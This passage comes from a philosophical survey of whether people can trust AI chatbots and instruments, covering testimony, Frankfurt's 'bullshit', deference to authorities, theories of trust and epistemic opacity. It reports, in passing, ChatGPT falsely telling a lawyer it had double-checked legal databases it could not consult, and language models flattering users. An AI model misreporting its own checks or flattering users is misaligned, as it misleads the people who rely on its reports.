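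The case counts against Faulkner's reply but not against Hardwig. The physicists have the evidence, even though they don't believe what it supports. This suggests that a machine's lack of beliefs need not rule out trusting it. But something must still provide the kind of grounds that came from the physicists' observations and from Stella's care in choosing her books.

Audi responds to such cases that if Stella would teach anything the school told her to, true or false, her pupils were lucky that the syllabus was sound, and they don't know what she taught them. If they have reason to think that the school only allows true lessons, they do know it, but partly because of what they know about the school. A chatbot's answers similarly depend on what its developer rewarded in training, so a careful user wants to know something about the developer.

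According to Zimmerman (2008), in *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book, testimony can give knowledge even if the speaker doesn't believe it, as long as it is "reliable, safe and sensitive". A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. Testimony is sensitive only if the speaker would not have given it had it been false. These conditions are hard for a chatbot to meet. One model in the dosing test wrongly approved so many doses that even its correct approvals were neither reliable nor safe.

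Even a much better model may give unsafe answers. Grindrod argues that a traffic report from Google Maps can be safe because the program would always produce the same report from the same data. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a user who asks the same question a minute later may get a different answer. If one reply in five is wrong, a user who gets a right one could easily have been misled.

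Lackey's argument also doesn't settle whether a chatbot testifies. Grindrod notes that Lackey still treats testimony as an act of communication, which on most accounts requires an intention to communicate. So a chatbot's words might give people knowledge without being testimony, as a thermometer's reading does.

Some philosophers have proposed new terms for machine outputs. Ori Freiman uses "quasi-testimony" for those that fall between a person's word and the reading on a scale. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends the term "AI testimony" and finds the extra category unnecessary. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that revising the vocabulary helps much. Bell suggests treating the machine as if it were a human witness, the way scientists use a model, and then asking whether the differences between machine and human matter to the question.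 For example, a patient can't follow the reasoning of a specialist or of a diagnostic program, so an argument for trusting the specialist anyway may also apply to the program, unless that argument relies on the specialist's honesty.

### Is it all bullshit?

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit, as the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word. Unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. An example is a student who hasn't done the reading and tries to sound well informed.

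Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. Their argument for the softer charge is short:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text and not accurate text.
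4. So in either case it is indifferent to the truth of what it produces.

They add that the output is bullshit even when it is true, since bullshitters are often right. They also object to calling false outputs "hallucinations", because the term suggests that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature site, objects that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents, and says the danger lies in systems that simulate expertise without any logical grounding. Hicks, Humphries and Slater had foreseen part of this objection. They admit that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, even though a rock is also indifferent to the truth. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like statements of fact.

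But so does a talking thermometer, which has no intentions, and nobody would call its "thirty-nine degrees" bullshit. The obvious difference is that its makers built it to get the temperature right. If that is the difference that matters, the second premise does little to support the charge, which depends instead on what developers have built the system to do.

The third premise was more plausible for a network trained only to predict text than it is for models that developers also reward for answers that pass a check. Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves suggest that a selection process can give a system something like goals. By that reasoning, a model selected for correct proofs has correctness as a goal, at least in mathematics. The charge is more convincing where developers reward whatever answers people prefer, because people may prefer a confident answer to a true one.

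### Checking a stranger and checking an instrument

A user who can't rely on a chatbot's word can still look for signs that an answer is true. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, goes through five ways in which people judge claims they come across online, and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them:

| What people look at | Why it helps with human sources | The problem with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
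| Authority | Experts have reputations | It has a model of how people talk about a subject, not of the subject |
| Style | People who write like physicists usually know some physics | Training gives it an expert's style whether or not the content is right |
| Plausibility | A sincere and plausible claim is often true | It doesn't separate guesses from assertions, so this exposes only absurd claims |
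| Answers one already knows | A source that gets these right probably gets the next one right | It can do well on one topic and badly on the next |
| Other sources | They can expose a mistake | A second chatbot adds little, and with better sources one hardly needs the first |

Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science. ChatGPT attributed it to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the thesis's name shows that the last two are wrong. In a more serious case, a judge fined two American lawyers in 2023 for citing court decisions that didn't exist. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that it had double-checked the legal databases, which it couldn't consult.

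These examples are old, and many chatbots can now search the web and link to what they find, so a lawyer can open the judgment and assess it without relying on the chatbot. The warning about known answers still applies. Models did so unevenly on the dosing questions that a user who had tested one on a few familiar cases could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rest.

Grindrod is more optimistic, mainly about narrower tools. Grindrod groups the beliefs people take from such programs with those taken from thermometers and compasses, not with perceptions, memories or testimonial beliefs. On this view, they are justified by an inference that p is probably true, because the instrument is reliable on such matters and indicates p. In this sense they reduce to other kinds of belief, and a user needs positive reasons to think the instrument works.

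To show that there is no automatic right to believe a machine, Grindrod imagines that an app of unknown origin turns up on Bertrand's phone. One of its messages is that someone in California has read his paper and was not impressed. Bertrand would be foolish to believe this without knowing anything about the app's accuracy. Burge argues that people are entitled to believe what they are told, but Grindrod thinks this argument doesn't apply here because an app isn't a member of a community of rational speakers.

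People can get the positive reasons by using Google Maps for a few weeks and checking whether traffic jams are where the app shows them, by asking a friend who has done so, or by believing the manufacturer's figures. The last two are ordinary testimony, so someone who reduces machine-based beliefs to inference still depends on other people. Google Maps answers only a few kinds of question about roads, whereas a chatbot takes questions about anything, so calling a chatbot reliable is a much bigger claim, and a few weeks of use support it much less.

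Grindrod sees a further difference from older instruments. If a thermometer starts giving odd readings, a user who doesn't understand it can turn to others in her community who do. Nobody fully understands how a large trained network reaches a particular output, so its users don't have that support.

### Should an authority's word replace one's own reasons?

If a machine has passed these tests and is much better than its user at some kind of question, the user has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that when we recognise someone as an authority, their judgement should replace our own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Philosophers call this preemption.

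The main argument for preemption is about track records. If a student is right 70% of the time about a certain kind of yes-or-no question, and her teacher is right 95% of the time, she can also be right 95% of the time by always adopting the teacher's answer. If she sticks to her own answer in a random half of the cases where they disagree, she will be right only 82.5% of the time, and doing so in any other random share of those cases would also make her less accurate than the teacher.

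Dellsén quotes another of Zagzebski's arguments in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*. A person trusts her own judgement because she is conscientious and has certain abilities. If other people are equally conscientious and able, consistency requires her to trust them as much as herself. This argument is hard to apply to machines because it depends on the believer being like the people she trusts. The argument from track records uses only the figures, so it applies to machines too.

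Rico Hauswald has argued that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. Bell reports that Hauswald starts from the fact that people already defer to things that don't testify or have no beliefs, and revises the concept of an authority to include machines. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies that language models can't take responsibility or be held accountable, and so can't be authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate they are. Both objections may be right about what should be called an authority or an expert. But the argument for adopting the more accurate answer has no premise about responsibility or expertise, so it isn't refuted by denying that machines are authorities or experts.

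Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but rejects preemption. Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, in which the user treats the machine's output as a weighty reason and combines it with her other reasons. Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is a machine. An authority's verdict may not take account of everything the user knows, and a machine's success may lead users to assume that it does. A machine may also help determine what its users read, which makes its mistakes harder to notice. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict has no reasons left to examine.

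### A nightingale in late June

The two views give different numbers. For example, a woman hears a bird singing after dark and wonders whether it is a nightingale. The song sounds right, but it is late June, when most nightingales have stopped singing, so she puts the probability at 0.3. Her phone has an app that identifies birds from sound alone. It correctly identifies nightingales 95% of the time and correctly rejects other birds 95% of the time. Tonight it identifies the bird as a nightingale.

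If she replaces her opinion with the app's, her new probability is 0.95. To combine the two, she can imagine 1,000 evenings like this one:

| | App answers "nightingale" | App answers "other bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Nightingale (300 evenings) | 285 | 15 |
| Other bird (700 evenings) | 35 | 665 |

The app answers "nightingale" on 320 evenings and is right on 285 of them, so the probability is 285/320, or about 0.89. (This assumes that the app's mistakes are independent of whatever her own estimate is based on.)

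On both views she should believe that it is a nightingale, but replacement leaves a 5% chance of error and weighing leaves 11%. The difference hardly matters for a birdwatcher, though it could matter a great deal if the question were whether a mushroom is poisonous. The gap grows when the user has strong evidence of her own. If it were November and she had put the chance of a nightingale at 1%, weighing the same answer from the app would raise it only to about 16%, while replacement would still give 95%.

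The figure of 0.95 rests on the hidden assumption that the user thought beforehand that a nightingale was exactly as likely as not. If she ignores what she knows about the season, she still relies on an estimate of how common singing nightingales are, but it is a bad one.

A defender of replacement can answer that an app that ignores the time of year isn't an authority on birdsong in November. This is fair, but it means the user has to know what the app takes into account before she can decide whether to defer to it.

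Now suppose the app does use the date. If she lowers its estimate because it is late June, she counts the same evidence twice. If the app gives a probability of 0.95, already takes into account everything she knows, and is correct about 95% of the time when it gives that figure, she should adopt it. If it gives only a yes or no, she needs to know how often its yes answers are correct in late June. She can't get this from the overall rate or from the calculation above, which assumed that the app did not use the date.

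In this case a believer in total evidence ends up doing what Zagzebski recommends, because the machine's answer already reflects the user's reasons. Much of the practical dispute is therefore about whether the answer reflects the user's evidence. With a chatbot, the user can often make sure that it does. If the man with the sore back has liver disease, he should mention it and ask again, or ask a pharmacist, rather than try to work out how far to discount the reply about acetaminophen.

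Lange gives a rule for deciding when to hold back. Users should withhold or reconsider deference to a machine that counts as an authority if:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated it;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees; or
- the user has independent reasons that it plausibly didn't consider.

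Otherwise they should defer. The second condition resembles Hardwig's exceptions for biased experts. A chatbot has no career to protect, but the company that makes it wants to sell it. Bell also mentions that language models tend to flatter their users, which is much like an expert giving in to pressure.

The last line of the rule fits poorly with the rest of Lange's view. If none of the four conditions holds, the user just defers, and it is unclear what weight her own reasons still have. This is close to preemption with a list of exceptions. Lange also thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest, when they have been through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results.

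### What happens to experts who defer

Lange worries that doctors, lawyers and engineers who always defer to a machine will lose the skills they need to notice when it is wrong. A radiologist who signs whatever the program reports is only passing on its decisions, and won't be much help with a kind of scan that was missing from the program's training. Lange argues that the total-evidence view reduces this risk, because experts have to stay alert to mismatches and new evidence.

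This is a good reason to keep practising but a poor reason to believe any particular diagnosis. If the program is right far more often than the radiologist, her patient today is better off if she accepts its diagnosis, even if doing so weakens her skills. Watching for exceptions also gives her much less practice than making every diagnosis herself.

Dellsén offers a way to separate the two aims, in an argument about human experts that also applies here. A doctor giving a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her. She need not believe her own report, all things considered. She gives it because agreement between experts means more when they have judged independently.

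Suppose two doctors are each right 90% of the time about a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If their errors are independent, they agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time. If the second doctor copies the first, they always agree and are right 90% of the time. Likewise, a hundred doctors who repeat the same program's answer provide no more evidence than the program does.

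A radiologist could therefore read each scan and record her verdict before seeing the program's. When the two differ, she could believe the program unless she has noticed something it probably missed. This keeps her in practice and preserves a second, partly independent opinion, but it saves her no time.

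## Trust and mere reliance (from 1986)

A radiologist who accepts a program's diagnosis relies on the program. Whether she can also trust it depends on what trust adds to reliance. Moral philosophers had written little about this when Annette Baier complained of their "strange silence" in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Most of their later work on trusting machines starts from the distinction she drew there between trust and mere reliance.

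### Betrayed, let down or disappointed

Baier pointed out that people can rely on someone they no longer trust. After a poisoning at the local shop, customers may still have to buy food there. They may count on new security guards to scare off the poisoner, and on the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want them to stay unharmed. On this account, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. People who trust someone accept that he could harm them but don't expect him to.

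Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people may react when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but they couldn't have complained that he had let them down, because he wasn't keeping time for them. People who trust someone can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

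Many later philosophers dropped the middle phrase and made betrayal the mark of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* collects cases that count against this. A goalkeeper trusts a defender to cover the near post, and the defender doesn't. A stranger gives the wrong time to someone who asks. An author misses the deadline she agreed with a journal's editor. In each case somebody has misplaced their trust, but "betrayal" is too strong a word. If the author had sent the finished article to a rival journal, the editor might well feel betrayed, because their arrangement called for some loyalty. The paper therefore defines trust as reliance on others within a joint activity, and holds that betrayal is possible only where the activity depends on loyalty.

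The missing phrase matters for machines. It would be odd to feel betrayed by a chatbot that got a drug dose wrong, but just as odd to feel betrayed by the stranger who gave the wrong time, and people do trust that stranger. So the oddness doesn't show that nobody can trust a chatbot, and a critic also has to show that a chatbot can't let anyone down.

### Goodwill, betrayal and commitment

Suppose the man with the sore back tells the chatbot he has just taken a cold remedy containing acetaminophen, and it still approves a full dose of tablets on top. He takes them and falls ill. Did he trust the chatbot, or only rely on it?

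On Baier's theory, he trusted the chatbot only if he relied on its goodwill. It may have wished him a quick recovery, but goodwill would require it to want him to recover, and it is doubtful that it wants anything. If he accepts this and still counts on its answers, he relies on it without trusting it, as Kant's neighbours relied on Kant.

The philosopher Karen Jones added a condition in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, she held that when we trust people, we also expect them to be "favorably moved by the thought" that we are counting on them. If the man types that he is counting on the chatbot, it may reply more carefully. That is the right sort of effect, but the chatbot meets Jones's condition only if the thought that he is counting on it produced the extra care.

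Goodwill theories face counterexamples even when applied to people. A patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Jones later gave up her theory. She worried that "goodwill" explains very little if it covers every decent motive.

Richard Holton, a British philosopher, proposed in 1994 that trust adds to reliance a readiness to feel betrayed. This readiness is part of treating others as responsible for what they do, rather than as objects. Holton thought a machine could only disappoint us. But his condition concerns the person who trusts, so the man could meet it. If he has talked to the chatbot every evening for a year, he may well feel betrayed by the wrong answer. He would then have trusted it, though mistakenly if the chatbot isn't responsible for what it does. Holton's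 critics complain that he doesn't explain when feeling betrayed is justified, since people sometimes fail us by accident.

Katherine Hawley argued in 2014 that to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it. Her theory leaves out motives and feelings. If her partner came to rely on her to cook dinner every night, he wouldn't be trusting her to do it, because she had never committed to it. Commitments can be implicit, and some come with a role.

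Hawley's condition is the one a chatbot comes closest to meeting, because a chatbot can behave as promised without an inner life. But a commitment, like the assurance Moran describes, makes whoever gives it answerable, and nobody can hold a chatbot to a commitment. The man can hold the company to its promises, so on Hawley's theory he could trust the company.

The link between trust and commitment is not perfect either. The philosopher Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, so he trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. He felt betrayed when they saved the officers first anyway.

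### The case against trusting machines

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission called for "trustworthy AI", and applied the phrase to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that this is a mistake. Ryan lists five components of trust between people, and finds that AI can have only the first three:

| Component | Can it apply to AI? |
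|---|---|
| Confidence that the other will do it | yes |
| Belief that the other is competent | yes |
| Vulnerability to what the other does | yes |
| The possibility of betrayal | no |
| The right motive, such as goodwill or a sense of what one ought to do | no |

Some theorists hold that the first three are enough, because trusting someone just means predicting that they will perform. Ryan replies that this is only reliance. Ryan also thinks that calling it trust does harm, because it encourages people to think of machines as human and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use them.

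This argument depends mostly on how Ryan defines trust. An economist who calls any confident bet on someone's behaviour "trust" can agree with Ryan about everything AI lacks and still say that people trust it. The claim about responsibility is more interesting because it concerns the effects of using the word "trust", which don't depend on the correct definition. Ryan also deals only with systems built for particular tasks, not with machines that converse about almost anything.

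Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, considers such machines. To avoid choosing between theories of trust, Pritchard looks for one condition that every trustworthy informant must meet, and proposes that informants must present what they believe to be true. A liar who has the facts wrong may tell the truth by accident, but he still betrays a listener who trusted him. Pritchard makes a similar point about Lackey's teacher, who teaches evolution without believing in it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they learned that she doesn't believe them.

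According to Pritchard, generative AI can't meet this condition because it doesn't understand the language it produces, so it can't believe or disbelieve its output. In this respect it is more like a thermometer than a liar. People who trust it as they would trust a person misunderstand what kind of thing it is.

Pritchard's condition is open to doubt. In this version of the story, the teacher hides her beliefs, and that may be what would upset her pupils. If she had announced on the first day that she would teach what the evidence supports, whatever she herself believed, they could have trusted her to do so and would have had no reason to feel betrayed. This suggests that commitment matters more than belief. Pritchard could accept this and still deny that people can trust a chatbot in this way, provided that a chatbot can't commit itself to anything.

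The premise that generative AI has no beliefs is also disputed. Pritchard supports it by arguing that developers train these systems on vast numbers of examples of human thought, and that imitating thought is not thinking. Pritchard describes the lack of real understanding as the general consensus but acknowledges some dissent, citing a 2023 survey of the debate by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer. John McCarthy, who argued with Searle about the Chinese room, wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs.

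Functionalists also have reason to doubt the premise. If a language model uses the information that a cold remedy contains acetaminophen to work out a safe dose, answer later questions and correct a user who denies it, then on their view the model may have a state that functions enough like a belief to count as one. If it does, Pritchard's argument fails, but Baier and Hawley would still have objections, because a machine could believe what it told the man without caring what happened to him or having promised him anything.

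Pritchard leaves open whether AI agents might one day deserve this kind of trust, but doubts it, because developers build them on generative AI. In a separate argument based on safety, Pritchard argues that generative AI doesn't deserve even the trust skydivers place in a parachute.

### Ropes, calendars and cars

People often say they trust things, as when climbers trust their ropes or survivors of earthquakes no longer trust the ground. Philosophers who follow Baier treat this as a loose way of talking about reliance. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that it describes more than reliance. To trust a thing, in this sense, is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. A walker in a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but she doesn't trust it, so she examines it before each step. On firmer ground, she thinks about something else.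 Similarly, people who trust an online calendar follow it without wondering whether it is right.

This attitude is a disposition not to question, so it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt. Nguyen uses it to explain why people feel betrayed by objects. Once they stop questioning an object, it becomes part of how they think and act, much like their memory or their hands. When it fails, they feel something sharper than disappointment, as they do when their memory fails. Nguyen doesn't think a rope deserves moral criticism, and presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside trust in people.

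The man with the sore back trusts the chatbot in Nguyen's sense if he reads its reply and takes the tablets without questioning it, but a woman who checks every answer against the package leaflet does not. Someone adding numbers who uses a carried 1 without questioning her memory has the same attitude as the man. Burge argued that she is entitled to it, but Nguyen's definition doesn't settle whether she is, since a swindler's victims have the attitude too.

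Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that Nguyen's account and the older ones give opposite verdicts on the same cases. Three examples show the pattern:

| Case | Goodwill or commitment | Unquestioning attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours set their clocks by Kant without a second thought | reliance | trust |
| A father counts on a babysitter's goodwill and promise, but keeps ringing to check | trust | reliance |
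| A climber has stopped thinking about her rope | reliance | trust |

Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, defends trust in artefacts with a different argument. Jones had written that "One can only trust things that have wills". Nickel replies that this leaves people's anger at machines unexplained. If a driver merely predicted that her car would start, its failure should puzzle her and lead her to revise the prediction, but she may be furious with the car. It is unreasonable for someone who bet on heads to be angry with a coin for landing tails, but reasonable to be annoyed with a coin that won't work in a vending machine, because it is supposed to work there.

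Nickel concludes that trusting an artefact involves judging it worth relying on and feeling entitled to its performance. "Entitled" here means that the artefact ought to work because that is what it is for, not that one has warrant for a belief. Nickel aims to show only that people have this attitude, not that it is ultimately legitimate. A driver who kicks her car, for example, may admit five minutes later that it was silly.

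Perhaps people who trust a device are trusting its makers. Nguyen attributes a view of this kind to the American philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who holds that a user who feels betrayed by a phone really feels betrayed by its manufacturer. This view explains blame well, and it fits Hawley's theory because companies can have commitments.

Nickel objects that a driver who turns the key relies on the ignition itself to fire, since the manufacturer's employees don't fire it. Nguyen adds that a climber with an old rope needs to know what has happened to that particular rope, and she can't learn that from the maker's good intentions.

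These objections show that trust in a device isn't only trust in its makers, but the makers still matter. The man can trust the chatbot's company to have tested it on questions about medicines and reported the results honestly, which would give him a reason to rely on its answers in general. But nobody at the company had seen the answer he received, so nobody there had vouched for it.

In later work on medical AI, Nickel gives the makers a larger role. Doctors who let a diagnostic program make judgements for them expect the program to do its job, but they blame its designers if it fails. Viehoff objects that if the feeling of betrayal belongs with the designers, the trust does too. This doesn't seem to follow, since a homeowner can expect a lock to hold and still blame the locksmith when it gives way.

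### Distrusting a machine

Viehoff asks which concept of trust people should ideally have, and finds that none is clearly best as long as everybody uses and understands the same one. In practice, people may mix them up. Ryan fears that they will call machines trustworthy in the thin sense and then feel about them as they feel about trustworthy people. The research Viehoff mentions gives this fear mixed support. In work published in 2020, people who were willing to rate the trustworthiness of AI were no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. But a 2022 study suggests that laypeople trust untrustworthy AI more readily than untrustworthy humans.

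Viehoff's main argument is that if nobody can trust machines, nobody can distrust them either. Distrust is more than not relying on someone. A person can decide not to ask a colleague for help because the colleague is busy, without insulting them. On Hawley's theory, to distrust someone is to believe they have a commitment but not rely on them to keep it.

Suppose a patient suspects that her hospital's scheduling program puts people like her at the back of the queue. If machines can't have commitments, she can't say that she distrusts the program. She can say only that she doesn't rely on it, and even that may be false if the hospital gives her no choice. The manufacturer could dismiss her complaint as a confusion about what a program is. Viehoff thinks that when large companies sell technology that few people understand, losing the language of distrust would probably do more harm than the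 gullibility Ryan fears, but accepts that this is partly an empirical question.

Ryan has a partial answer. The patient can call the program unreliable or unfair, and she can distrust the hospital and the manufacturer. These complaints are more precise, and they name somebody who can act on them. But she may have good reason to suspect the program long before she knows who designed it, who supplied its data, or which of them made the mistake. Until then, it is useful for her to be able to say that she distrusts the program.

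Trust can also change the person who receives it. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car, half expecting trouble, hoping that their trust will make him more responsible. A user can't improve a chatbot by trusting it, but Viehoff suggests that designers may feel some pressure to meet the standards of trust if people openly judge machines by them.

### Trustworthiness without motives

Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define what makes an AI system trustworthy without requiring it to have human motives. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, derive an AI's obligations from its function. As Choi summarises their view in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, an AI is trustworthy for a task if it is obliged to complete the task and has a strong enough disposition to do so. It has this obligation if completing the task is its function, which may come from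 its design or from its history, as with a heart's function of pumping blood.

This fits the way people talk about tools, since everyone agrees that a smoke alarm is supposed to go off when there is smoke. It is harder to say what a chatbot is for. If its developers designed it to give accurate information about medicines, it failed to meet its obligation when it gave the false answer about acetaminophen. But if they rewarded whatever answers users liked, its function may be to please users. In that case, a chatbot that approved the extra dose would have met its obligation and been trustworthy at pleasing the man, though that would be no use to him.

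*Trustworthy artificial intelligence* drew several replies. One, *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), adds that besides the technology being reliable, the other agents involved must be trustworthy. This helps with the pleasing chatbot, because a company that passes such a chatbot off as a source of medical advice isn't trustworthy.

Marchal and colleagues, of Google and Google DeepMind, focus on behaviour rather than function. They want AI systems to show competence, to behave truthfully and humbly "regardless of their internal states", and to make claims that people can test. To make its claims testable, a system should be able to present its evidence and state when its conclusion would no longer hold. A reply to the man would then include a warning that the answer changes if he has liver disease or has taken anything else containing acetaminophen. He could check both points without knowing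 any pharmacology.

A humble tone proves little by itself, because developers can train a model to sound modest as easily as to sound confident. Marchal and colleagues also hold that a system's trustworthiness depends partly on the institutions around it. Human experts are more credible because other experts review their work and they face penalties for dishonesty, and AI systems would need institutions that provide similar checks.

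In August 2026 Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, proposed a framework for professional settings where mistakes are serious. They ask what makes a particular user's reliance on a particular output warranted. They take accuracy for granted and add three conditions, all of them necessary:

- **Humility:** the system makes the limits of its competence clear, tells users what to do about them, and keeps doing so when users press for a firm answer.
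- **Access:** users can find out what evidence supports each claim, and can question or correct the output.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice:** the system treats users and others affected as people with knowledge of their own, and doesn't brush aside their experience.

They don't assume that AI systems believe or know anything, and ask only whether the outputs work as if they did.

These are sensible aims for designers, but warranted reliance may not require all three. If a hospital has tested a dosing program on a huge number of cases like today's and found almost no errors, it seems reasonable for a nurse to rely on it even if she can't inspect its evidence. Access to the evidence matters more when the program's record is poor or unknown. Humility seems more likely to be necessary, because a nurse needs to know whether the record covers today's case.

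The condition about injustice combines a concern about evidence with a concern about respect. If the man writes that ibuprofen always upsets his stomach and the reply doesn't take this into account, the advice is worse because it leaves out evidence. The chatbot's designers may also have failed to treat him with respect. That would be wrong even if the advice were correct, but it wouldn't make the advice less likely to be true.

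### Who answers for an error, and when to stop checking

Much of this dispute would disappear if people stopped using the word "trust". Ryan and Nguyen could agree that a climber relies on her rope without thinking about it, that the rope has no motives, and that she will be more than disappointed if it breaks. They would differ only over what to call her attitude. The choice of word may still affect how people behave. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, notes that official documents still use "trustworthy AI" despite strong criticism, and examines the legal, psychological and other reasons offered for using the term. But the choice of word doesn't settle whether a chatbot has beliefs, who must answer for its errors, or when its users may stop checking its output.

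If the chatbot's answer makes the man ill, somebody ought to explain what went wrong, stop it happening again and perhaps compensate him. The chatbot can produce an apology, but it can't compensate him. Whether he trusted it or only relied on it makes little difference here. When a lift falls, its owner and the maintenance company have to answer for it, even though people rely on lifts without thinking they have goodwill.

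It matters more who committed to what. A company that advertises a chatbot for health questions has invited people to rely on its answers, and small print about possible mistakes doesn't obviously withdraw the invitation. A user who ignores a prominent warning to ask a pharmacist about his liver disease bears some of the responsibility. Hawley's theory is useful here even if she was wrong about trust, because people who apply it look for commitments, which companies often put in writing.

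Nguyen is right that people have to stop checking somewhere, since nobody has time to question everything they rely on. A rough rule is to compare the cost of checking with the loss it would prevent on average. If the chance of an error is p, an error costs L, and a check that would catch it costs c, then checking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c. With some invented figures:

| | Chance of a serious error | Cost of the error | Average loss without checking | Cost of checking |
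|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 1 in 1,000 | 1 hour wasted | 3.6 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Chatbot's answer about a dose | 1 in 100 | 1 week in hospital | about 100 minutes | 2 minutes |

On these figures, people should stop checking the calendar and keep checking the doses. A two-minute look at the leaflet is worthwhile unless the chatbot makes fewer than about one serious error in 5,000 answers.

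The rule assumes that the user knows the chance of an error, and someone who never checks won't notice if that chance rises. A rope wears out, and a company may replace the model behind a chatbot without its users noticing. So it makes sense to check a few answers even when each check takes more trouble than it saves on average, because the checks also show whether the chatbot has become less reliable.

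People have a further reason to stop checking what others tell them. A woman may be hurt to learn that a friend has been checking everything she tells him, and people sometimes take each other's word out of respect. But the man with the sore back wrongs nobody by checking what the chatbot told him.

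## Opaque computation: is a good track record enough? (from 2004)

A user who checks some of a chatbot's answers learns how often it is right, but not how it arrives at them. In 2004 the American philosopher Paul Humphreys described a similar problem in a book about the computer simulations scientists had come to depend on. Some simulations were too fast and complex for anyone to follow, and he thought scientists should stop insisting on being able to follow them. They could treat such a program as a black box and improve it by trial and error. Philosophers still disagree about whether a good track record is then enough to justify believing the results, and neural networks have made the question harder.

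### What nobody can follow

In 2009, Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to people who do not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is right. Often people could learn these steps. For example, a pocket calculator is opaque to most of its owners, but an engineer could explain it to them. A process is essentially opaque if human beings could never know all its relevant steps, given the limits of their minds and lives.

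Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that people can fail to know a computation's steps in two ways. They may have no access to the steps because the computer discards each one as it goes, or they may have a complete record but be unable to check it all. Appel and Haken's printouts are an example of the second, since one of the harder clusters would have taken a person about five years to check.

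Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects to the emphasis Humphreys put on speed. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer goes by too fast to watch, but a programmer can read the log afterwards. Large programs defeat people because of their size and complexity, and someone who reads every line may still not see how the lines work together. Creel separates three things a person can know about a program:

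| What one knows | An example of what goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The algorithm: the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs | Climate modellers add patches that make the program run but have no basis in theory, until nobody can say what procedure it follows |
| Its realisation in code | Two standard cosmology packages contained coding errors that nobody in the field noticed until researchers compared their results |
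| The particular run, with its hardware and data | Cosmic rays flip bits in a telescope hanging from a balloon and corrupt its measurements |

A person can have any one of these without the others. The programmer of a cosmology package may know which algorithm she meant to write and still have made a mistake in the code.

Trained networks are opaque in a further way. People chose the equations in a climate model, even if patches later obscured them. With a network, people write the training procedure, and training produces the procedure the network follows. Its developers can print every weight and, if the network is small, trace each multiplication as it classifies a picture. As Creel says, they still don't know why it classified the picture correctly or how much each unit contributed. They can inspect the code and the run without knowing the algorithm, which is why researchers had to investigate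 how a language model adds 36 and 59.

Creel thinks Humphreys gave up too early, because people who understand a program can catch errors that its results don't reveal. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. Some of them called a proposal to let neural networks choose which to keep "a nightmare". If a network threw away the interesting collisions, its record would still look good, because nobody would see what it had discarded. The physicists could test it on simulated collisions, but only on kinds they had thought of.

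### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek accept that people can't follow such processes but argue that they don't need to. Their theory, computational reliabilism, applies reliabilism to computer simulations. It holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

The theory asks for more than a good record that nobody knows about. Ordinary reliabilists hold that people can be justified by a reliable process even if they have no idea that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek also want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they accept four sources of such reasons:

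- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
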